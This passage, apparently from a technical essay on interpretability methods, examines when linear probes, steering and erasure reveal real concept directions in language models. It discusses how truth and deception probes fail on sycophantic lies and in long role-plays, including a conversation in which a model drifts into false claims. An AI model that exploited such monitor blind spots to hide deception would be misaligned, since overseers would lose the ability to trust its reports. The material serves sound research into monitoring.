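Other results are harder to attribute to vocabulary. Word vectors separated pain only weakly from intense positive experiences (0.66–0.71), while the pain direction separated them in every language model. Tagliabue and colleagues also compared conversations in which a user mistreats the model with ones in which the user is suffering. In the language models, readings along the pain direction were 1.03 standard deviations higher for mistreatment, while in four sets of word vectors the difference ranged from −0.44 to 0.30. When the researchers changed insults such as "You're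 an idiot" to "I'm an idiot", the language models' readings rose only about half as far above those for neutral conversations. The readings therefore depend on who the target is, although the direction may represent the pain of whoever speaks next rather than the model's own.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and averaged its activations to get a direction for each one. They told the model not to use the emotion's name or its synonyms. The original stories are not public, so Barenholtz used a replication with 12 emotions. Averaged word vectors distinguished each emotion from the others with an average AUC of 0.84–0.88 and identified the correct one 41–51% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing. A story that avoids the word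 "desperate" can still mention things that tend to accompany it in text, such as an arrest, a lost job or a wife leaving.

Sofroniew and colleagues also ran a test that kept the vocabulary almost constant. They told the model that a user had taken Tylenol for back pain and varied only the number of milligrams, from a safe dose to a dangerous one. Readings along the emotion directions changed with the dose. An average of word vectors cannot capture that the same number is dangerous in this sentence and harmless in another.

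They then added emotion directions to the model's activations while it chose between pairs of activities. Adding the "blissful" direction to an activity raised its preference rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" direction lowered it by 303. The example ratings they give range from 583 to 2,465. Static vectors can't be tested this way because they don't produce choices.

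## When does the choice of label, score or coordinates hide linear structure that is there?

A pooled R-squared can make a model's map look better than it is. Researchers can also miss a simple direction because they chose the wrong label or scale for a linear probe. When the probe fails, they may conclude that the network stores the concept nonlinearly or not at all. The best-known case involves the board game Othello.

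### Black and white, or mine and yours

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and a move can flip the opponent's discs. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from random legal games. The training data did not include board states. The researchers trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Nonlinear probes worked well and linear ones poorly, which suggested that the model stored the board nonlinearly.

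In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed the label for each disc to "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. They did this because Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players.

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy, from worst to best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 62.2–75.0% |
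| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 63.4–98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 90.9–99.6% |

A linear probe on an untrained network got at most 37% right.

The two labels are closely related. Let c be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, let t be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's, and let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Then

c = m·t.

Suppose the activation stores m and t along separate directions. A linear probe for colour computes αm + βt + b, which must be positive for black and negative for white. The two black cases, (m, t) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1), require α + β + b > 0 and −α − β + b > 0. Adding these gives b > 0. The two white cases require α − β + b < 0 and −α + β + b < 0, and adding these gives b < 0. No α, β and b can satisfy all four conditions, even if the model stores m and t without noise.

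This may also explain why the linear probe reached only 75% accuracy. Averaged over a game, a little under half of the squares are empty, so a probe that identified every empty square but did no better than chance on the colour of the others would score about 73%.

On one player's turns, t is constant, so colour and ownership are the same label up to a sign. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda reports that a linear probe trained only on those turns was nearly perfect, and that it worked reasonably well on the other player's turns once he flipped its output. Nanda suspects that the original nonlinear probe read m and t from the activations and multiplied them itself.

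Before this result, Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, had predicted an underlying linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote both papers, had expected a truly nonlinear one. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the model's activations also made its moves fit an edited board about as well as the original team's edits with a nonlinear probe. It left an average of 0.10 errors in the predicted set of legal moves, compared with 0.12 for the nonlinear method and 2.72 with no edit. Nanda had earlier taken the success of the nonlinear edits as moderate evidence for a nonlinear code.

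Researchers who choose the label after seeing the activations can make almost any representation linear in something, so relabelling can also be a way to avoid ever admitting failure. Nanda and colleagues imagine a model of physics with a neuron that stores the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron is nonlinear in distance but linear in squared distance, the quantity that appears in Newton's law of gravity. For Othello, though, there are independent reasons to prefer the new label. The rules treat both players alike, and some of the model's attention heads, which pass information between moves, attend only to "my" moves or only to "yours".

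### Numbers on a logarithmic scale

A probe can target the right concept on the wrong scale. Suppose a network stores a number x as a single coordinate equal to log₁₀ x, and we fit a straight line from that coordinate to x.

| True number | Coordinate | Best linear prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1,975 |
| 10 | 1 | 123 |
| 100 | 2 | 2,222 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 4,321 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 6,420 |

Predicting the number x linearly from the coordinate gives an R-squared of only 0.58, although the coordinate determines x exactly. Predicting log₁₀ x instead gives an R-squared of 1. Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the values, is 1 on either scale. R-squared also depends on the range of numbers. For the whole numbers from 90 to 110, it would exceed 0.999 even on the raw values, because the logarithm is nearly straight over that range.

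AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, looked for such a scale in six language models. They gave each model numbers close to powers of ten in prompts that asked it to copy them. They then reduced the activations to one dimension, once with PCA, which ignores the numbers' values, and once with partial least squares, a kind of linear probe that finds the direction that varies most closely with those values. For each method, they estimated the ratio by which the gap between consecutive powers of ten grows at each step. A ratio of 10 means a linear scale, 1 means a logarithmic scale, and less than 1 means even stronger compression. The table gives results from the best layer for each method.

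| Model | Rank correlation, PCA | Gap ratio, PCA | Gap ratio, linear probe | R² of the linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 2.62 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 4.65 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 1.15 | 0.67 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 14.87 | 0.81 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 2.00 | 0.73 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.93 | 1.33 | 1.93 | 0.68 |

In Mistral, the numbers look logarithmic under PCA and roughly linear under the probe, although the probe's ratio is very uncertain (standard deviation 8.28). AlQuabeh and colleagues explain that the probe is fitted to the raw values, so it favours directions that spread the large numbers apart. Its moderately high R-squared therefore hides the compression that PCA reveals.

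Part of this scale could come from the length of the numbers. Each power of ten has one more digit than the last, so a direction that tracked only the number of digits would look logarithmic. As a control, the researchers used random letter strings of matching lengths. In Pythia and Mistral, PCA ordered these strings by length with a rank correlation of 0.89, almost as high as for numbers. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, it ordered letter strings better than numbers (0.56 against 0.41). However, the main direction explained more of the variance for numbers (31–60%) than for letter strings (16–24%).

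*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) addresses this objection more directly. The logarithm of a number explained 55–63% of the variation in distances between activations, while the number of digits explained 8–15%. The paper also argues that a logarithmic code is close enough to linear over short ranges for linear probes to succeed. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) found a similar scale in models' answers, where the difference between two numbers' logarithms fitted judgements of their similarity better than the plain difference did.

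The simplest remedy is to train the probe to predict the logarithm of the number. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) did this with Mistral-7B and reached an R-squared above 0.998 on one dataset, even with ordinary decimals and scientific notation mixed together. R-squared fell to 0.51 in a harder setting, so the right scale does not guarantee a good fit. Rank correlation cannot replace R-squared here, because it is 1 for any increasing relation, linear or not.

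### More concepts than dimensions

In superposition, a linear probe can fail even with the right label and scale. As we saw, it cannot recover the strengths of three independent concepts from two numbers. It can also fail to detect whether a concept is present. Suppose the three concept vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and each activation is again the sum of these vectors, weighted by the concepts' strengths. The strengths are never negative, and at most two concepts are active at once.

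| Strengths of concepts 1, 2 and 3 | Activation | Is concept 1 present? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 0 | (1, 3) | Yes |
| 1, 0, 3 | (−2, −3) | Yes |
| 0, 0.5, 0.5 | (−0.5, 0) | No |

The third activation lies exactly halfway between the other two, so a linear probe's output there is the average of its outputs at the other two. If both of those outputs are above the threshold, the average is too. The third activation has a different label from the other two, so no linear probe can classify all three correctly.

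The strengths can still be recovered from the activation. The three vectors add up to zero, so adding the same amount to every strength leaves the activation unchanged. But only one of the possible sets of strengths has no negative values and at least one zero. Finding that set requires taking a minimum, which is nonlinear.

An ordinary test might miss this failure. If concepts 1 and 3 never occur together in the training data, the first coordinate is positive exactly when concept 1 is present, so a linear probe detects concept 1 perfectly on that data. It then fails on (−2, −3), where both concepts are present.

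Barin-Pacela and colleagues simulated this with 50 to 10,000 concepts and tested on combinations left out of training. They compared linear probes with sparse coding, which searches for a few concept vectors that add up to each activation. With the true concept vectors, sparse coding gave about 97% accuracy at every size. With vectors learned from data, it was more accurate than the linear probe for up to 500 concepts (92% against 83%) but less accurate for many more. At 5,000 concepts, the learned vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones.

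They also estimate that if 100 of a million concepts are active at once, a nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions and a linear one about 20,000. A typical language model has 4,096 dimensions, which would fall between the two. But the formulas behind these figures describe only how the requirement grows, and the estimates set the unknown constants to 1, so they don't show that real models are in this range.

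In language models, linear probes did almost as well as sparse coding. Across eight text-classification datasets, probes averaged 95.6% in Gemma-2-2B and 92.2% in Pythia-70M, compared with 95.8% and 92.4% for sparse coding. But these datasets do not hold out combinations of concepts, so they cannot test for the predicted failure, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that does. Superposition has therefore been shown to hide concepts from probes in theory and in simulations, but not yet in language models.

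### A concept that needs two directions

Many methods look for one direction per concept. Suppose a network places the seven days evenly around a circle. Along the direction that points to Wednesday, Tuesday and Thursday have the same reading, 0.62, so this direction can't distinguish them. Plain numbers are also a poor label for a circle. A linear probe that predicts the day's number from 1 to 7 reaches an R-squared of only 0.66, but two linear probes, one for the sine of the day's angle and one for the cosine, recover the position exactly. The two probes would work equally well if the circle contained only seven separate clusters, as Gupta and colleagues concluded.

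Engels and colleagues count a two-dimensional pattern as a combination of simpler features if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. The circle does not split this way, because the sine must be 0 when the cosine is 1, so it counts as a single feature.

This definition depends on the inner product, because it allows rotations but not stretching or shearing. Suppose latitude and longitude vary independently and evenly, and a network stores them along directions 45 degrees apart. The activations then fill a slanted parallelogram, and no rotation makes its two coordinates independent, so location counts as one irreducible feature. Whitening turns the parallelogram into a square, which splits into two features. In other cases whitening can hide structure, for example by making opposites look orthogonal.

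### Diagnosing a failed probe

BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1* was a public contest about a failed probe. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, trained a small network to detect eight properties of short texts, such as whether a text mentions food. One 64-dimensional layer represents seven of the properties linearly, but not the eighth. Contestants had to find the exception and explain it.

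A linear probe and a nonlinear probe both had an AUC of at least 0.995 for seven properties. The exception was whether the text mentions a country, for which the linear probe had an AUC of 0.487, no better than guessing, and the nonlinear probe 0.987.

Further analysis showed that the network had reused the food direction. Simplified to one number, its code looks like this:

| Text mentions | Reading along the food direction |
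|---|---|
| Neither food nor a country | −3 |
| A country only | −1 |
| Both | 1 |
| Food only | 3 |

The sign of the reading indicates food, and its distance from zero indicates country. In the real network, the square of this reading alone predicted country with an AUC of 0.976.

As in Othello, holding one property fixed makes the other linear, so country becomes linear once we fix whether the text mentions food. Among texts that mention food, a low reading indicates a country, and among the rest, a high reading does. Reversing the reading for texts without food raised a linear probe's accuracy from 43% to 93%. Without this reversal, a linear probe for country reached 99% one layer earlier and 96% one layer later. The failure at the middle layer therefore shows only that this layer does not represent country linearly, not that the network lacks the concept or never represents it linearly.

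The nonlinear probe's success also shows only that the information is present, not how the network uses it. Contestants described the same layer as a bullseye in a plane, as distance from zero along the food direction, and as a product of country and food. Each description predicted country with over 90% accuracy or a comparable AUC. Researchers can tell which one matches the network's computation only by changing the activations and seeing how the output responds.

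## Can transfer tests and interventions show that a direction is real?

A probe's score on one dataset doesn't show whether its direction still follows the concept under other conditions, or whether the model uses that direction. Researchers test the direction under other conditions by applying it to data in which something else has changed (a transfer test). They test whether the model uses it by altering the activations and observing the output (an intervention).

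If a claim is that a linear map can read the concept, Lee and colleagues call it a claim about formation. A claim about use holds only if a specified change to the activations produces the corresponding change in the output.

### Training in one condition and testing in another

Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is high when a review describes a film as frightening, and the second is high when it describes a film as funny. Praise for a horror film sits at (2, 0), praise for a comedy at (0, 2), and hostile reviews of both at (0, 0). A probe that adds the two numbers and uses a threshold of 1 classifies every review correctly, including new ones. A probe trained only on horror films relies on the first number, which is high only in praise for horror films, so it classifies every comedy review as hostile and scores 50% on a balanced set of them. A probe that detected approval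 in general would also classify the comedy reviews correctly.

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues call the score on such a test cross-condition generalisation performance, or CCGP, in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (2020). They train a linear decoder on some conditions, test it on the others, and average over the possible ways of splitting the conditions. Their parallelism score is the cosine between the directions that separate the concept's values in different conditions. For the film reviews, those directions are (2, 0) and (0, 2), so the score is 0.

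Bernardi and colleagues recorded neurons in monkeys that had to work out which of two unannounced sets of rules applied. Just after an image appeared, a decoder could read the current rules from one part of the prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP), a decoder's accuracy on conditions left out of its training, was at chance. The researchers also trained a small network to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was even and whether it was above 4. A linear decoder could separate the digits almost perfectly for all 35 ways of splitting them into two groups of four, but CCGP was significantly different from chance only for the two trained properties.

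CCGP for the rules fell significantly when the monkeys made mistakes, while ordinary decoding accuracy did not. This contrast is weaker than it sounds, because the two measures fell by similar amounts on average in both prefrontal areas (0.07 against 0.06 in one, 0.07 against 0.05 in the other), and the estimates for ordinary decoding were much noisier.

CCGP can also fall below chance. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, a decoder trained to tell left from right for a player's own position scored 0.73 on the prey the player was chasing and 0.32 on the other prey. A score that far below 0.5 means the same direction carries the information with its sign reversed.

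Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, gave language models a similar task with nonsense words. In some sessions, a model needed only one error after the rules changed to correct its answers for the other words. CCGP for the rules was 0.850 in those sessions and 0.754 in the rest. Ordinary decoding was also higher in those sessions, at 0.862 compared with 0.788, so the difference was not specific to transfer. When the researchers trained models to make the coding directions parallel, the share of successful sessions rose from 16.2% to 43.2%. However, that training used labels for the hidden rules, so it may have taught the models something about the task as well as changing the geometry.

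### Reversing a correlation

A harsher test reverses a correlation that held in training. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, looked for a direction that shows whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. In their training data, 95% of singular subjects came in simple phrases, and 95% of plural subjects had a clause attached, such as "that the father visits". They tested the directions they found on data with the same correlation, no correlation, and the reverse correlation.

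Their method, CARE, learns one direction w₀ that all conditions share and, for each condition z, a correction w_z at right angles to it:

p(plural) = σ(w₀·h + w_z·h + b)

σ again turns a number into a probability, and both vectors have length 1. If the condition is unknown, one can use w₀ alone. The table gives results for layer 10 of GPT-2. The steering ratio is the probability of the original verb form divided by the probability of the opposite form, both measured after steering. Lower is better, and a value below 1 means steering reversed the preference.

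| Direction | Accuracy: same / no correlation / reversed | Steering ratio: same / no correlation / reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 93.3% / 50.0% / 6.0% | 1.68 / 0.72 / 0.31 |
| Logistic regression | 93.2% / 56.6% / 19.2% | 19.2 / 22.3 / 27.8 |
| CARE, shared part | 99.4% / 90.9% / 84.5% | 7.00 / 8.91 / 11.2 |
| CARE, both parts | 99.7% / 92.0% / 85.9% | 1.90 / 2.22 / 3.71 |

A probe based only on the type of phrase, and not on number, would score 95%, 50% and 5%. The difference of means scores very close to that, yet it worked best for steering.

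A mixture of the two features could explain both results. Suppose the activation is

h = a·u + 3b·v,

where a is 1 for plural and −1 for singular, b does the same for the type of phrase, and u and v are orthogonal unit vectors. The two labels agree in 95% of training examples, so their correlation is 0.9 and the difference of means is 2(u + 2.7v). Reading an activation along u + 2.7v gives a + 8.1b, whose sign depends only on the phrase. But adding the whole difference of means to a singular example moves a from −1 to 1. If later layers choose the verb from the component along u, the verb changes as intended. Successful steering therefore does not show that a direction represents the named concept alone.

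Across three tasks and four models, a version of CARE was the most accurate method in 28 of 30 settings. On a new collection of harmful and harmless prompts, the shared direction from Gemma-2B reached 79.7% accuracy, compared with 66.5% for the best alternative. But at one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the best direction for harmful prompts fell to 44.5% under reversal, which is worse than chance. The corrections can also bring the correlate back. In Ministral-3B, the shared part alone scored 79.4% on reversed sentences, but adding the corrections lowered the score to 6.1%. CARE can use only the conditions that a researcher has thought to label.

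Karlekar and colleagues propose checking what the corrections contain by giving each example the correction for the wrong condition and measuring how much accuracy falls. In artificial data where the shared direction carried the whole concept, swapping the corrections made almost no difference. Accuracy fell sharply where the concept's direction differed between conditions.

### Truth directions that fail to transfer

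A common direction can exist even when a transfer test fails. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B for truth in definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds. The probes were nearly useless (an AUC of about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. They did equally badly when a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, which makes a true statement the unexpected one. Yet a single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, so the narrower training sets had not been enough to find that direction.

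Ying and colleagues could predict transfer from the angle between two probes' weights, but only with the right inner product:

cosine(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B),

where Σ is the covariance of the test data. This cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer scores, and the Euclidean one explained 56%. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) found the same contrast in eight combinations of models, layers and concepts.

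The close fit is less surprising than it looks because the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' outputs on the test data. Probe B was trained on that kind of data and is almost perfectly accurate on it, so if A's outputs correlate strongly with B's, A must be accurate too. The cosine is still useful because invertible linear changes of coordinates don't change it.

### Directions that flip within a conversation

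Transfer can fail even within one conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions with each possible answer filled in. They trained a logistic regression to tell factual answers from non-factual ones. To judge it, they added up, over all questions,

reading for the factual answer − reading for the non-factual answer.

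A negative total means the direction has flipped. This happened after a few turns in which the user declared an "opposite day" and the model gave false answers. The researchers therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, so that the probe could not succeed just by detecting which answer the prompt called for.

They then replayed a conversation in which the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The new direction still worked for general science questions but flipped for questions about chakras. When the model played both sides of an argument about its own consciousness, the readings alternated with the speaker. Science-fiction stories in the prompt had much less effect.

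The model's own answers also changed, with accuracy on the chakra questions falling from 77.8% without the conversation to 0% after it. One explanation is that the direction follows whatever answer fits the role the model is playing, and that the opposite-day examples were too narrow to separate this from truth. Another is that the model encodes truth differently as the conversation develops. The experiment covers only a few conversations and does not distinguish between these explanations. Under either one, a monitor that relied on this direction would have labelled false claims about chakras as factual.

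Lampinen and colleagues also steered the model with a related direction, taken just before the answer. With no conversation, this pushed the model towards "yes". It still did so after the conversation about consciousness, but after the one about chakras it pushed the model towards "no". A successful test in one long conversation therefore does not guarantee success in another.

### Erasing a concept

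Unlike steering, which adds a direction, erasure removes one. Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, in which researchers remove a property from the activations and measure how much the model's predictions worsen. They compare this with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. If the model was using the property, removing it should worsen the predictions more. Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy on a property did not predict how much removing that property affected the model's predictions.

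An early erasure method trains a probe, removes its direction, and repeats the process until new probes fail. A later one, LEACE, needs a single step. For one yes-or-no concept it replaces each activation h with

h′ = h − c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / (cᵀΣ⁻¹c),

where c is the covariance between the activations and the label, and μ is the mean activation. In the terms of the section on correlated concepts, it reads the concept with the filter and subtracts the pattern. Afterwards the label has no correlation with any coordinate, so no linear probe can do better than a constant guess. LEACE achieves this with the smallest average change to the activations.

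The effect of erasing a concept is hard to interpret when that concept is correlated with another. In Network A, where the labels a and b have a correlation of 0.8, erasing the first concept turns the coordinates (a, b) into (0, b − 0.8a). In the 90% of examples where the labels agree, the second concept's coordinate shrinks in magnitude from 1 to 0.2. Any change in the model's behaviour could therefore come from damage to the second concept. Deleting only the first coordinate would avoid this damage, but a probe could still predict the first concept from the second with 90% accuracy.

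Erasure can also miss a concept that the model uses nonlinearly. In the simplified version of BlueDot's network, the value is −1 or 1 for texts that mention a country and −3 or 3 for texts that don't. If all four values are equally common, both groups average 0, so LEACE would change nothing, even though the distance from zero still shows whether a text mentions a country.

Ying and colleagues used erasure to separate general truth directions from specific ones. By repeating the method, they found several mutually orthogonal directions that worked for every kind of truth in the analysis. After removing four of these, they still found directions that worked for one kind of truth but were close to chance on the others. Steering along the specific directions made the model more confident in correct answers, while steering along the general one made it slightly worse. The direction that transfers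 best as a probe may therefore not be one the model uses.

### Swapping part of an activation

A third intervention copies one part of an activation from a source input into a base input. If the part is a single direction d of length 1, the new activation is

h′ = h_base + [d·(h_source − h_base)] d.

If d encodes gender, replacing the value along d in the representation of "king" with the value from "queen" should change the model's answers about gender and nothing else. Swapping has an advantage over adding a vector, because the new value along d is one the model produced for a real input. Distributed alignment search learns which directions to swap, although the researcher fixes their number in advance.

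Even so, a swap can create a pathway that the model does not normally use, a problem described by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first follows the concept but has no effect on later layers. The second is 0 for every ordinary input but changes the output when it is not 0. The base is (−1, 0) and the source is (1, 0). If we replace the base's component along d = (0.71, 0.71) with the source's, the result is (0, 1) and the output changes, so it looks as if d carries the concept to the output. Copying the whole source activation gives (1, 0), which leaves the output unchanged, so researchers should always run that comparison.

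### When steering works without identifying a direction

Many steering vectors can have the same effect on a model's output. Let J be the matrix that gives the change in output for a small change in activation. If Jn = 0 for some vector n, then J(v + n) = Jv, so steering with v + n has the same effect as steering with v. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) use this argument in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* to show that behaviour alone does not determine a unique steering vector.

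Their experiments are weaker evidence than their algebra. They added random vectors of length 1, orthogonal to v, and found that the scores for traits such as politeness barely changed. That is weak evidence if v is much longer than 1. They also compared two ways of extracting a sentiment vector in Llama-3.1-8B. The two vectors had a cosine of −0.54 but similar effects, which could also be because neither had much effect.

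*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) gives better evidence, because its vectors had a measurable average effect. Braun used seven kinds of prompt to build steering vectors for 36 behaviours of Llama-2-7B-Chat. For the same behaviour, vectors from different kinds of prompt had cosine similarities of 0.07 to 0.86, but no kind of prompt was clearly best.

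A change in a model's internal reading for a concept is not enough to show an effect on its behaviour. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) steered a 7-billion-parameter model with vectors for 53 mathematical concepts, using unrelated prompts. The internal reading moved in the intended direction for 36 of the concepts, but the model almost never mentioned the target concept, with or without steering.

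### When steering fails

Braun's vectors often failed on individual prompts. For about a third of them, steering made the desired answer less likely, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% between behaviours. Two measurements on the training activations predicted which behaviours would respond well. One was the average cosine between the steering vector and the differences for individual pairs of examples. The other was the separation between the two groups along the steering direction:

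d′ = |mean₁ − mean₂| / √((variance₁ + variance₂) / 2).

Suppose the pairs for a behaviour differ by (1, 2) or (1, −2) equally often. The difference of means is (1, 0), and its cosine with each pair's difference is 0.45. Adding this average change gives no example the change it needs. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single line approximates the behaviour poorly. That conclusion fits the data, but the evidence is a correlation across 36 datasets, so some other property of the behaviours that are hard to steer could be responsible.

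Braun also found that fitted classifiers could completely separate the two groups even for behaviours that steered badly. This does not show that the model represents those behaviours linearly, because the classifiers separated the same 1,000 activations they were trained on, in 4,096 dimensions, where Cover's formula predicts that almost any labels would be separable.

Steering can therefore fail because the vector is poor, the strength is wrong or the code is nonlinear. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) distinguishes layers that do not yet contain the concept, where no steering method can work, from layers that contain it in a form the difference of means cannot use, where a nonlinear method might work.

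### Checking a reported direction in order

No single test rules out every error, but the tests fail in different ways. The tests below start with those that need only stored activations and end with those that need new data or new runs of the model.

| Step | Error it catches | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State which sense of "linear" is claimed, and whether the claim is about formation or use | Evidence for one claim presented as evidence for another | A precise claim that is false |
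| 2. Run the matching null comparison | Success from memorising, random features or vocabulary | A correlate that only the trained model represents |
| 3. Vary the inner product | Angles and shares of variance that depend on the coordinates | A probe that reads a correlate under every inner product |
| 4. Score within groups | A high pooled score from differences between groups | A correlate that also varies within groups |
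| 5. Break the correlations | A direction that mixes in a known correlate | A correlate that nobody labelled |
| 6. Transfer to new conditions | A direction that works only where it was trained | A correlate present in every condition tested |
| 7. Intervene | Information that the model does not use | A mixture that steers well, or a real concept that needs another vector |

A hypothetical team reports a "deception direction". They asked a model to play a salesperson who either lies or tells the truth, then computed the difference between the mean activations for lies and for honest answers in a middle layer. This direction separates lies from honest answers with an AUC of 0.96, and its cosine with a direction for false statements is 0.05. The team concludes that the model represents deception separately from falsehood.

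The AUC is evidence that a linear probe can decode something about these answers. The cosine is their only evidence for a separate representation, and they have no evidence that the model uses it. They also need to define the label, and they settle on "the model asserts something that it denies when asked directly, without the role".

For the null comparison, they shuffle the labels, test an untrained copy of the model, and average fixed word vectors over the same answers. If the word vectors reach an AUC of 0.88 because the lying salesperson uses more superlatives, most of the original score can be obtained without a language model. They also recompute the cosine after standardising and after whitening. If it rises to 0.5 under either one, they can no longer cite near-orthogonality as a finding about the model, although the AUC result still holds.

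The lies are concentrated in scenarios about used cars and insurance. When the team scores the direction within each scenario, the AUC drops to 0.81. The team then collects cases that separate deception from its usual correlates: honest mistakes, true statements chosen to mislead, and prompts that request a lie but get the truth. They balance these cases or fit all the labels with joint regression. If the direction responds to honest mistakes as strongly as to lies, it is closer to a falsehood direction than a deception direction.

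To test transfer, the researchers try the revised direction on sycophantic answers and late in long role-plays, two settings where truth directions have failed. If it fails there, they train on several kinds of deception together before concluding that these kinds have nothing in common. They leave at least one kind out of training so that they can test transfer on it.

Finally, the team steers against the direction and compares the effect with that of random vectors of the same length. They also erase the direction, and swap it between honest and dishonest answers to the same question. If the model lies less, that would be evidence that it uses the direction. If it also refuses more requests or becomes less confident about everything, the direction probably represents more than deception. If nothing changes, the direction might still work as a detector in the conditions where it passed,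 but the team would have no grounds for saying that the model uses it to lie.
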